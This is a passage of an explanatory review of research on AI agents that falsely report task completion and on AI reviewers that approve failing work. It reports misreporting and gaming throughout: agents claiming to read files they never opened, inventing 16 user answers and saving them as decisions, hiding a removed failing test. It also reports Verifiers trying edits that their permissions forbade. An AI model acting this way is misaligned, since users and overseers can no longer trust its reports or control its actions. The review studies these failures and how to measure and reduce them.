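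An agent's closing report can contain claims about steps and claims about results, which need different evidence. "I read all 240 files" is a claim about steps, and someone can refute it from a log of the agent's actions without judging the quality of the work. "Your refund has been processed" is a claim about a result, and someone has to look in the database to check it. An agent can be right about its steps and wrong about the result, as when it runs every test it promised but delivers a broken program. It can also skip half the files it claims to have read and still happen to find every fault.

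### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses a set of tests called OverclaimBench to examine agents' claims about the steps they took. An agent gets a folder of files and must write a one-page brief about them and describe how it scoped its review. The five tasks are a security audit, a check of computing infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from 519 documents.

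Eight of the 12 models were commercial and ran in their developers' command-line tools, while the other four were open-weight and ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit within every commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of space doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

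The researchers counted a file as opened if the output of any tool the agent used included a line found only in that file. A search that returned one such line was enough, but seeing the file's name was not. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each of the 774 incomplete reviews with the list of unopened files:

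| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The misleading runs are the 622 in the top two rows, 80.4% of the total. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Some omissions are harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, so a participant who checked that claim would find no mistake. But it had opened only 136 of the modules, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it.

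Models can also report such gaps properly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the proofs line by line and told the user that 113 unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The form of misleading reports varied by model. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the 12 models, with misleading reports after 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and all of those reports contained an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6's reports contained an explicit false claim after only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but after another 65.9% they didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Counting only explicit false claims would have ranked Grok-4.6 as the most honest model.

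The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

Part of this difference may come from the mix of tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the errors were hard to spot. The link between reading and finding defects is clearer. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. An agent that falsely claims a full review therefore hides that it left lines unread, which would have given the user a reason to check again.

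The 80.4% figure describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' reports in general. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The AI judge gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, but it could have repeated the same mistake each time.

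### Claims that the task succeeded

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents' claims about their results. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each conversation, a script compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Advani calls a failed task a *false success* if the agent's last message claimed to have completed an action.

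The 9,876 conversations included 1,730 failures. Advani sorted these by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", or "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Agents claimed success in 45% of failures for the airline, 48% for the shop and 3% for the telecoms company.

A hand check of 200 messages matched the automatic labels in 91.5% of cases, but the search doesn't test whether the action reported in the message took place. An agent that made only one of two requested changes, and truthfully reported that one, could count as a false success.

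The telecoms rate may be low because the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed, which may have made the agent less likely to end on a false claim. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change anything. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one domain with 15 false successes, and the telecoms tasks differed from the others in other ways too.

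The rates also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers, but according to Advani, it used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success" 75.8% of the time.

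The 75.8% figure depends on which runs Advani counted. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so their status couldn't count as a judgement. Advani also left out runs that stopped without writing a status, including 1,042 from the other two designs. If all 1,042 failed and are counted as failures without a false claim, the rate drops to 49%.

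AppWorld tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are long outdated. Their results show that the problem isn't new, but are a poor guide to how common it is today.

### Robots and long programming tasks

Two robotics studies from autumn 2026 tested much newer models. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had agents control robot arms in tasks such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents saw the scene through cameras, had to decide when they were done, and never learned their score. In simulation, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%.

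Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, found lower rates on 25 other simulated robot tasks. To end an attempt, an agent filed a report that included a yes-or-no answer on whether it had succeeded. The three strongest combinations of model and software made 75 attempts each:

| | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
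| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

The attempts that ended without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Weaker models hit these limits far more often, which makes some of them look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim of success, but 70 of its 75 attempts ended without any claim. Gemini 3.6 Flash finished more of its reports, and 19 of its 37 claims falsely reported success.

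Across all nine combinations, agents reported an outcome after 146 failed attempts and claimed success in 74 of those reports (51%). They also reported an outcome after 175 successful attempts and claimed failure in only two, one from GPT-6 Astra and one from Claude Opus 5. If agents were merely bad at judging their work, they would probably reject good work more often.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex claimed success in 15% of its failures in Lyu and colleagues' study and 70.9% in Bai and colleagues' study. Lyu and colleagues recorded only 20 failures, too few for a precise rate, but even the upper end of the 95% interval is only 36%. The studies used different tasks, robots and forms of final report. Perhaps a direct question about success makes agents more careful, though neither study tested this. Researchers can't assume that a model's false-success rate in one setting will hold in a new study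 with people.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined 45 failed runs on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. All the runs used the model Kimi K3 in one *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and handles errors. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report, and each time it wrote that it had verified every requirement.

At least some of those agents had run checks. The benchmark's acceptance tests were hidden, so the agents had to create their own. In one task, an agent had to design a game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 60 from its own model of the console with frame 40 from the actual design, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. A truthful "yes" would have misled a participant who asked this agent whether it had tested its work.

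The sample covers one model in one harness and contains only failures. The harness prompts the model to re-check every requirement before it finishes, which may have encouraged the wording. But if an agent writes the same sentence after nearly every run, readers learn little from it about whether the work is finished.

### How much a success report tells a participant

A participant who reads "task complete" wants to know how likely the work is to pass. The share of failures that end in a false claim of success doesn't measure this directly, because it leaves out the successful runs.

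In RUIBench, Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of its simulated episodes and in 74% of those it declared complete. A participant who knew its overall success rate would therefore have learned little from its declaration, because it declared most of its failures complete as well as nearly all its successes. Codex succeeded in about 72% of its episodes and in 78% of those it declared complete.

Success reports were more informative in CodeActionBench. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of all attempts and in 95% (54 of 57) of those where it claimed success. For Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software, the success rate was 49% overall and 73% when it claimed success. Reports from the two AppWorld designs were much less reliable. They recorded "success" in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those (71%) had failed.

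### Real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research lab Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. An AI judge looked for *overselling*, meaning messages from the agent that would give a reasonable user a materially better picture than the evidence in the log supports. A second AI model argued against each case the judge marked as severe.

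Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The people, projects and models may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show why Transluce's rate was lower.

To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Transluce's judging instructions include one such case. An agent was supposed to ask a user 16 questions about a project, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from.

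In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce counts this as overselling, but not as severe overselling, so the 1.8% doesn't include cases like it.

It may seem that a rate near 2% contradicts the rates above 70% from the experiments, but they have different denominators. Zhang divided by all sessions, including those in which the agent did everything properly and had nothing to hide. The robotics rates divide by failures alone. The two kinds of rate are connected as follows:

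share of all sessions = share that fail × share of failures with a false claim × share of false claims that are severe.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of sessions leave work unfinished, agents claim success in 70% of those, and a quarter of these false claims are severe. Severe false claims would then occur in 1.75% of all sessions. The same agents could therefore claim success in most sessions with unfinished work, yet make severe false claims in only a small share of all sessions.

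The same recalculation is possible for the experiments:

| | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, misleading reports | 80% | 55% |
| Advani, airline and shop | 47% | 10% |
| Advani, telecoms | 3% | 0.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82% | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 71% | 20% |
| Lyu and colleagues, all nine combinations | 15% | 11% |
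| Zhang, severe cases in SWE-chat | Unknown | 1.8% |

The figures in the right-hand column are still much higher for most of the experiments than for the real sessions. In the experiments, researchers chose benchmark tasks hard enough to produce failures and counted every false claim, not just severe ones.

False claims of completion can make up a larger share of failures even as their number falls. Bai and colleagues compared ways of controlling the robot over 90 episodes each. When Claude Code issued one action at a time, it failed 38 times and claimed completion in 27 of those failures (71%). When it wrote short programs that could check the scene as they ran, it failed 22 times and claimed completion in 19 (86%). Its reports look less honest with the programs when measured as a share of failures, but a user would have encountered fewer false claims.

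*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites field data from Tang and colleagues, who analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because this is a share of misaligned episodes, it does not measure how many sessions contained a false report.

### Rewards for looking finished

Much of the training of AI agents is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that graders may reward the appearance of finished work. If a grader sees only the final answer, a confident but false claim of a complete review can score as well as a real review, and admitting a gap may score worse. Training often gives one score to an entire run, so it reinforces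 any false statement in a high-scoring run along with the rest.

There is some evidence that rewarding models for appearing to succeed can lead them to overstate their work. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing evaluators without a matching improvement in correctness. But OpenAI's account concerns one older model, and the OverclaimBench researchers did not test whether such rewards caused the behaviour they saw. Testing this would require training copies of the same model with different graders, some reading the full log and others only the closing report, and comparing how honestly the copies describe their work.

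OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps so many parts of training create pressure to look finished that fixing one does little, or perhaps another cause also contributes.

### Training that never separated doing from claiming

The same paper gives another explanation that doesn't depend on grader mistakes. Suppose every training task was short enough that the model always did what it reported. A model that had learned to report what it did would then behave the same, and get the same scores, as one that had learned to report completion at the end of every task. Their reports would differ only later, when a user handed over 519 documents and the model stopped reading partway through.

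Agents may overclaim because rewards taught them to, or because training never separated doing the work from claiming it was done. Both explanations fit the researchers' experience that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The reward explanation fits because an agent gains little by skipping work on a short task. A developer could tell the two apart by searching its training records for false reports, which should be present and have earned high scores if rewards were the cause, but should be rare under the other explanation.

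Both explanations suggest that agents will make more false claims when the work is long or difficult, but the evidence is mixed. METR found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the easiest of three levels and 70.1% at the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that made false claims may have thought they were finished. These were old models, and the rates are shares of failures, so the result doesn't refute either explanation.

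### Evidence the agent had but didn't use

Neither training explanation is needed if the agent mistakenly believes it has finished the task. Bai and colleagues tested whether the agents could have recognised their failures. They took false claims of completion from 23 tasks and gave a fresh AI judge the last camera images the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's failures and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex and its judge used the same underlying model, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain most of Codex's mistakes. In 92.1% of these cases, Codex had not looked at the scene again before it declared the task complete.

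This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, although it would be weaker if the judge also rejected many successful episodes. The judge started without a long history of attempts and had only one question to answer. Either difference could have helped, and an experiment would need to vary them separately to show their effects.

Sometimes an agent notices evidence of a problem and explains it away. In three of the 35 reports that Li and colleagues reviewed, the agent saw a discrepancy during its own checks but blamed something other than its work, such as a bug in its test. In each case, the grader later failed the item that the agent had dismissed.

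An agent can also miss an error by reading what it expects instead of what is there. OverclaimBench gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, which left no error to report. The paper suggests that the model recognised a familiar argument and didn't check the one on the page, but presents this as an interpretation.

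Agents' failure to use the evidence they have explains false claims about results better than false claims about the steps they took. Seeing from a photograph that a robot has misplaced a block takes some skill. An agent that opened one proof and claimed to have read 240 didn't need that skill, because it had the record of its own actions in front of it.

Some agents also notice a problem and then leave it out of their report. Zhang describes a session in which an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Its summary to the user had a green tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" and didn't mention the removed test. The omission is hard to explain as an oversight. It is what one would expect if training had favoured reports that make the work sound finished, though a single session can't establish the cause.

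In a study with divided roles, an agent may also lack evidence that the work is unfinished. If TeamBench's Planner leaves a requirement out of the plan, the Executor can do everything in the plan and sincerely report success, so better honesty training would not change the report.

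## Why AI reviewers approve failing work

A second AI agent can catch false reports of success if it finds problems that the first agent missed or didn't report. But reviewers often rely on the first agent's account of the work, and some approve failing work even without seeing that account.

TeamBench instructed the AI Verifier to check every requirement and approve the work only if it met all of them. But the Verifier can read only the requirements, files and test logs and cannot run anything, so every test result it sees comes from the agent it is reviewing. If the Executor in the pipeline example never tried a garbled order, the logs would show no failure, and the Verifier would have to find the fault by reading the code.

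### How TeamBench's Verifiers went wrong

Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 cases in which a Verifier approved failing work and found three recurring patterns. In one, the Verifier, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. In another, the Verifier, most often Gemini 3 Flash, repeated the Executor's claim of completion without comparing it with the requirements. In these two patterns, the Verifier's verdict adds no information about the work.

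In the remaining pattern, the Verifier tried to edit the work instead of judging it. A Verifier that repairs a program is doing the Executor's job, and nobody is left to review the repair. TeamBench's permissions block such edits, but Verifiers still attempted them. In a separate experiment, Verifiers tried to edit the work 256 times when only the instructions defined the roles and 72 times when permissions enforced them. The pass rates were about the same (42.7% and 40.5%), so blocking the edits did not noticeably improve the work.

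The rate at which reviewers approved failing work ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini approved 81% of the work that passed the grader, only four points more. With 199 verdicts, that difference could easily be chance, so Gemini's approval was almost worthless as evidence that work would pass. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 97% of passing work, so its verdicts were much more informative, even though it also approved a lot of failing work.

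The grader may have been too strict, and some of these approvals may have been correct. Even on tasks that cleared TeamBench's audit of its graders, though, the Verifiers approved 38.7% of the failing work, compared with 49.4% overall. Grader errors may explain part of this difference, but those tasks may also have been easier to review.

### When a review makes the work worse

A reviewer that approves too much can be worse than no reviewer. When Kim and colleagues removed the Verifier from teams working on 155 tasks, the mean partial score rose by 5.5 points.

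A Verifier can lower the score by asking for unnecessary changes. In one task based on a bug in Django, the Executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score. The Verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the Executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 without a Verifier.

Gemini 3 Flash filled every role in this experiment, and it was the worst of the three reviewers in the larger one. In that larger experiment, 16 of the 42 runs it rejected had passed the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 93 runs, none of which had passed. The loss of 5.5 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect a better reviewer would have.

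TeamBench's leaderboard shows no consistent harm from having a Verifier. Removing it lowered the pass rate for seven of the 13 models and raised it for five. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8% of the tasks with a Verifier and 33.3% without one, a difference of four tasks out of 90. Reviews can also prevent failures. On a task with a broken build in several programming languages, the Verifier rejected two faulty attempts before the team reached a full score.

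### Judges that read the transcript

Advani tested whether AI judges could recognise false success in customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. The judges couldn't inspect the company's database, but they could read what the agent had done and what its tools had returned. The five models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Each judge worked under five sets of instructions. In three, it read the whole conversation, the conversation without the agent's last message, or only the user's requests and the tool activity. In the other two, it read the whole conversation with a checklist or with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

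Advani measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The highest score for any combination was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message. With the message, it scored 0.576. It scored only 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information about the task wasn't the main problem. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored no higher than 0.573.

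According to Advani, judges approve failing work because they treat confident closing language as evidence of success. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than conversations that ended with an admission of failure. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because an agent's admission of failure is a good reason to conclude that it failed.

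A smaller test isolates the effect of wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite only the last messages of failed conversations so that they confidently claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Confident language can therefore mislead a judge, but it usually didn't in this test.

AI judges also approve failing code when they can't see the agent's message, so the message can't be the only reason for these approvals. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed judges only a bug report and the proposed repair, using repairs by 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol approved 40% of the repairs that failed the tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each approved about 66%. Some of those repairs may have been correct, since SWE-bench's tests are sometimes too strict.

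Li then randomly varied whether the judges also saw the agent's final message, and found no evidence that seeing it made them approve more failing repairs. Perhaps submitting a repair already implies that it works, so a message claiming success adds little. In Advani's test, the rewritten message replaced an admission of failure, which is a much larger change.

On the same tasks, the judges in Li's study also approved failing repairs from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The study can't show why, but a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to see in otherwise good code. If so, a judge that worked well with earlier agents could miss more failures as agents improve.

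### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false successes using words and word pairs that are more common in them than in real successes. On tau2-bench tasks that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, far above the best judge. They rely on the wording of the conversation and don't check whether, for example, a refund exists.

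Part of this advantage may come from Advani's labels. Every false success had a completion phrase in its last message, while a real success didn't need one, so a classifier could rule out some conversations by wording alone. However, hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed the result, and a classifier trained without the last message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone.

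Advani's practical comparison of the classifier with the judge is less fair. Flagging 10% of conversations for human review caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's conversations and 45% of the judge's. At the judge's rate, flagging 10% of conversations can catch at most 22% of false successes. The classifier still has the better AUROC, but its practical advantage is smaller than the reported gap.

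Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it performed much worse in a new setting. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on shop conversations, or the reverse, the best average AUROC was about 0.69. Adding training examples from the new setting (100 false successes and 100 failures that the agent had admitted) raised it to 0.83. Researchers would need to grade those examples first, so a classifier can't replace the grader in a new study.

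Advani's AppWorld results are weak evidence of how well either method detects failed work, because every run in that test had failed. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but the classifier only separated agents that recorded "success" from agents that recorded "fail", a status anyone can read directly from the database. A perfect judge of completion would have rejected both groups and scored about 0.5.

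### Judges that saw the answer

A test by Kim and colleagues shows how easily agreement between judges can mislead. To check whether AI judges found the grader's verdicts plausible, they had three models label 285 runs as pass or fail. The judges saw the requirements, a summary of the files, and the verdicts of both the Verifier and the grader. The researchers then repeated the test with the grader's verdict hidden.

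They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Grader's verdict shown | Grader's verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three judges (kappa) | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Runs passed by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Runs passed by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% |
| Runs passed by GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% |
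| Runs passed by the grader | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The three judges agreed with a kappa of 0.74 when they could see the grader's verdict, but their agreement almost disappeared when the researchers hid it. The judges had mostly copied the verdict rather than reached similar conclusions by examining the work, so Kim and colleagues use neither kappa to support their grader.

Gemini's leniency explains only part of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini passed similar shares of the runs, but often not the same runs, and their kappa fell from 0.91 to 0.27. Without seeing the grader's verdict, they matched it 82% and 83% of the time, less than the 86% a judge would have achieved by failing every run. The judges had only a summary of the files, so they may not have had enough evidence to do better.

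### What makes a reviewer independent

The hidden-verdict test suggests that an independent reviewer shouldn't see an earlier verdict. This applies even when the reviewer can check the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. Depending on the judge and the data set, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

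In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but invented 12 and analysed those instead. Without a note saying the work was complete, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 calls, never queried the real records and rated the work 95% complete.

Judges also deferred to the note after checking the work properly. For the two Claude judges, about 70% of the harmful reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the work because the expert had failed it.

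The notes in this experiment were unusually forceful, and on four of the five data sets they led reviewers to reject good work more often than to approve bad work. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, so false approval may be the greater danger when the work is code. An agent's "task complete" carries less authority than an expert's review, but even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

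Brown and colleagues found that a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by having the reviewer record a verdict before it sees anyone else's, then investigate any disagreement.

An independent reviewer also needs its own evidence. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the worker didn't use, because otherwise both can rely on the same outdated source and reach the same wrong answer. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checks for agents' work and gives an example from tau2-bench. One check accepted a conversation because the customer had given a date of birth. Veritas's check found no record of identity verification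 in the database and rejected the conversation.

Finally, a reviewer needs to be able to run the work, and then needs to run it. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), AI judges of simulation programs could run each program before deciding whether to trust its answer. Claude Haiku did so in 41.8% of its cases and Claude Sonnet in 22% (11 of 50), and they decided the rest by reading alone. Checking whether a reviewer ran the work requires a log of its commands, because the verdict doesn't include that information.

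Some errors in an analysis don't stop its code from running, and AI reviewers can miss them even when they have reliable evidence that the code runs. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) gave seven AI graders a separate report on whether each project's scripts ran and its paper rendered, then planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project. Only replacing the real data with simulated data lowered the scores substantially. This test used a single project.

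Using a different model as the reviewer may help, but it isn't enough. The models in Alexander's study scored their own work about nine percentage points higher than the other graders did. Much of that gap came from models that gave high scores to everyone's work, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own final projects lower than the other graders did. The choice of grader mattered more, since the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring graders differed by an average of 28 points on the same writer's work. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a perfect score to about half the projects it graded.

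As of late 2026, AI reviewers with tools can be useful but still make many mistakes. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer tasks. The best judge, GPT-5.5 in Codex, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7 approved a failed run in which the agent had posted a message to the wrong channel, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

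An independent reviewer of the shop's pipeline would get the ten requirements and the saved files, but not the agent's message that the pipeline was fixed. The reviewer would have to feed in a garbled order and look for it in the separate file. In doing so, it would be writing its own grader, and that grader can be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* produced checks for nearly every task, but those checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Researchers who use such a reviewer should first test it on work they know to be correct.

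## Study designs that narrow the gap

Researchers can reduce false pass verdicts by helping participants judge the work more accurately, for example by letting them run the program before they decide. They can also measure completion another way, so that a false verdict doesn't change the study's result. This second approach is safer wherever a grader exists, but better verdicts still matter for research on trust in AI and for the many workplaces that have no grader.

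### Better verdicts

TeamBench's human pilot tested none of the changes proposed in this part, and the evidence for them comes from AI agents or from people doing other tasks.

The most obvious change is to let the reviewer run the work, which TeamBench's Verifier can't do. Researchers could provide a disposable copy of the workspace, so that running the program can't alter the submitted files. Sessions would take longer, and someone would have to set up the copies. Participants shouldn't get the grading script, because they or their AI agents could fit the work to its checks. Participants could also copy their verdict from the script's output, and the verdict would then no longer show what they thought.

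Letting participants check their work may not be enough to make their reports accurate. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, gave AI agents simple jobs on a live file-storage service. In one job, the agent had to copy a file to a second site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. Agents falsely reported success 21 times, 20 of them after looking at the service. Six times the agent saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five times it took the accepted transfer request as proof of arrival, and four times it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. People might make different mistakes, so researchers should log which checks a participant ran and the results.

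A pass or fail button also forces people to guess about anything they haven't looked at. With a third option, "not checked", the participant in the pipeline example could have marked nine requirements as met and the one on garbled orders as not checked, and the shop would have known which requirement still needed checking.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a similar option in software that checks whether an AI agent's action took effect. The software can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", because a database may take a while to show a change. After an "unknown", it waits and checks again before repeating the action. In simulated office tasks, this reduced duplicate actions, such as sending a customer two welcome messages, but left the success rate about the same. The researchers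 had told the other agent to retry without checking, which made the comparison an easy one.

A hurried participant could choose "not checked" every time. Researchers should therefore report those answers as a separate category, because counting them as rejections would make participants who had checked nothing look like strict reviewers.

Asking people how likely the work is to pass, from 0 to 100%, takes a few seconds. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people were usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. If the same is true of reviewers, a company could send work back for another look whenever confidence is below 90%. The rating doesn't improve anyone's judgement, though, and it is useless if everyone enters 100%.

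Researchers could also pay for accurate verdicts, but a simple bonus may not encourage careful review. Only 4 of the pilot's 17 Hybrid sessions passed, so if a reviewer got $10 for a verdict that matched the grade, someone who rejected everything without looking would earn $7.65 on average. Perfect judgement would add only $2.35. If half the work passed, perfect judgement would add $5. Researchers can arrange this balance when they choose saved work for people to review, but not when people review work from a live session.

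A bonus based on confidence also rewards people for admitting doubt. Let *c* be the stated probability that the work passes, and let *y* be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A payment of

$10 × (1 − (*c* − *y*)²)

is highest on average when *c* is what the reviewer really believes. If the work fails, a reviewer who said 95% gets $0.98 and one who said 60% gets $6.40.

Both bonuses reward people for predicting the grader's decision, even when it is wrong. The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues suggested that payment may also do little to reduce sincere errors.

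### What a checkable claim must contain

Researchers can also ask for evidence on each requirement. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, show how specific that evidence has to be. They studied AITRAP, a live platform where AI agents work on problems together. A coordinating agent, which one of the researchers operated, announces repairs to the platform's code and declares that they have passed.

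Lei and Lei reviewed 179 announcements from six weeks and found ten claims about specific code changes. For each claim, they searched the named file for the safeguard that the agent said it had added, and they confirmed six. Eight of the ten announcements named the file and described the safeguard recognisably, which Lei and Lei considered enough for someone else to check the claim, but four of those eight claims failed the check.

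Lei and Lei say that a failed check can mean the fix doesn't exist, but their breakdown of the four failures includes no such case. Two of the safeguards were in a different file from the one the agent named. A third was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search had left out. The fourth appears to have been where the agent said it was, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own negative result. Matching code therefore existed somewhere for all ten claims. Lei and Lei didn't run it, so whether it worked is unknown.

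They also tested whether the file had changed at or after the announcement, and three claims failed. This test makes little sense, since an agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair would fail it.

Ten claims from one agent can't establish how often such claims are false. The study is more useful as a guide to what a claim needs before anyone can check it:

| A checkable claim gives | Reason | Pipeline example |
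|---|---|---|
| The requirement | "Fixed" could refer to any of ten requirements | Garbled orders go into a separate file |
| The full file path | Two folders can hold files with the same name | /shop/pipeline/load_orders.py |
| The version | Someone may edit the file later | The snapshot from the end of the session |
| A test and its result | Code can be present and still not work | Loaded one garbled order and found it in the separate file |
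| The rule for passing | Others can't repeat a check without its rule | The separate file contains that order and the sales table doesn't |

At two minutes per requirement, providing this evidence for the pipeline's ten requirements would take 20 minutes, while the median Hybrid session lasted three minutes. The form may also make people check things they would normally skip. The shop would welcome the extra checking, but it would distort a study of how people usually approve AI work. Researchers could give the form to a random half of participants, which would also show whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

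### Accepting completion only when the final state shows it

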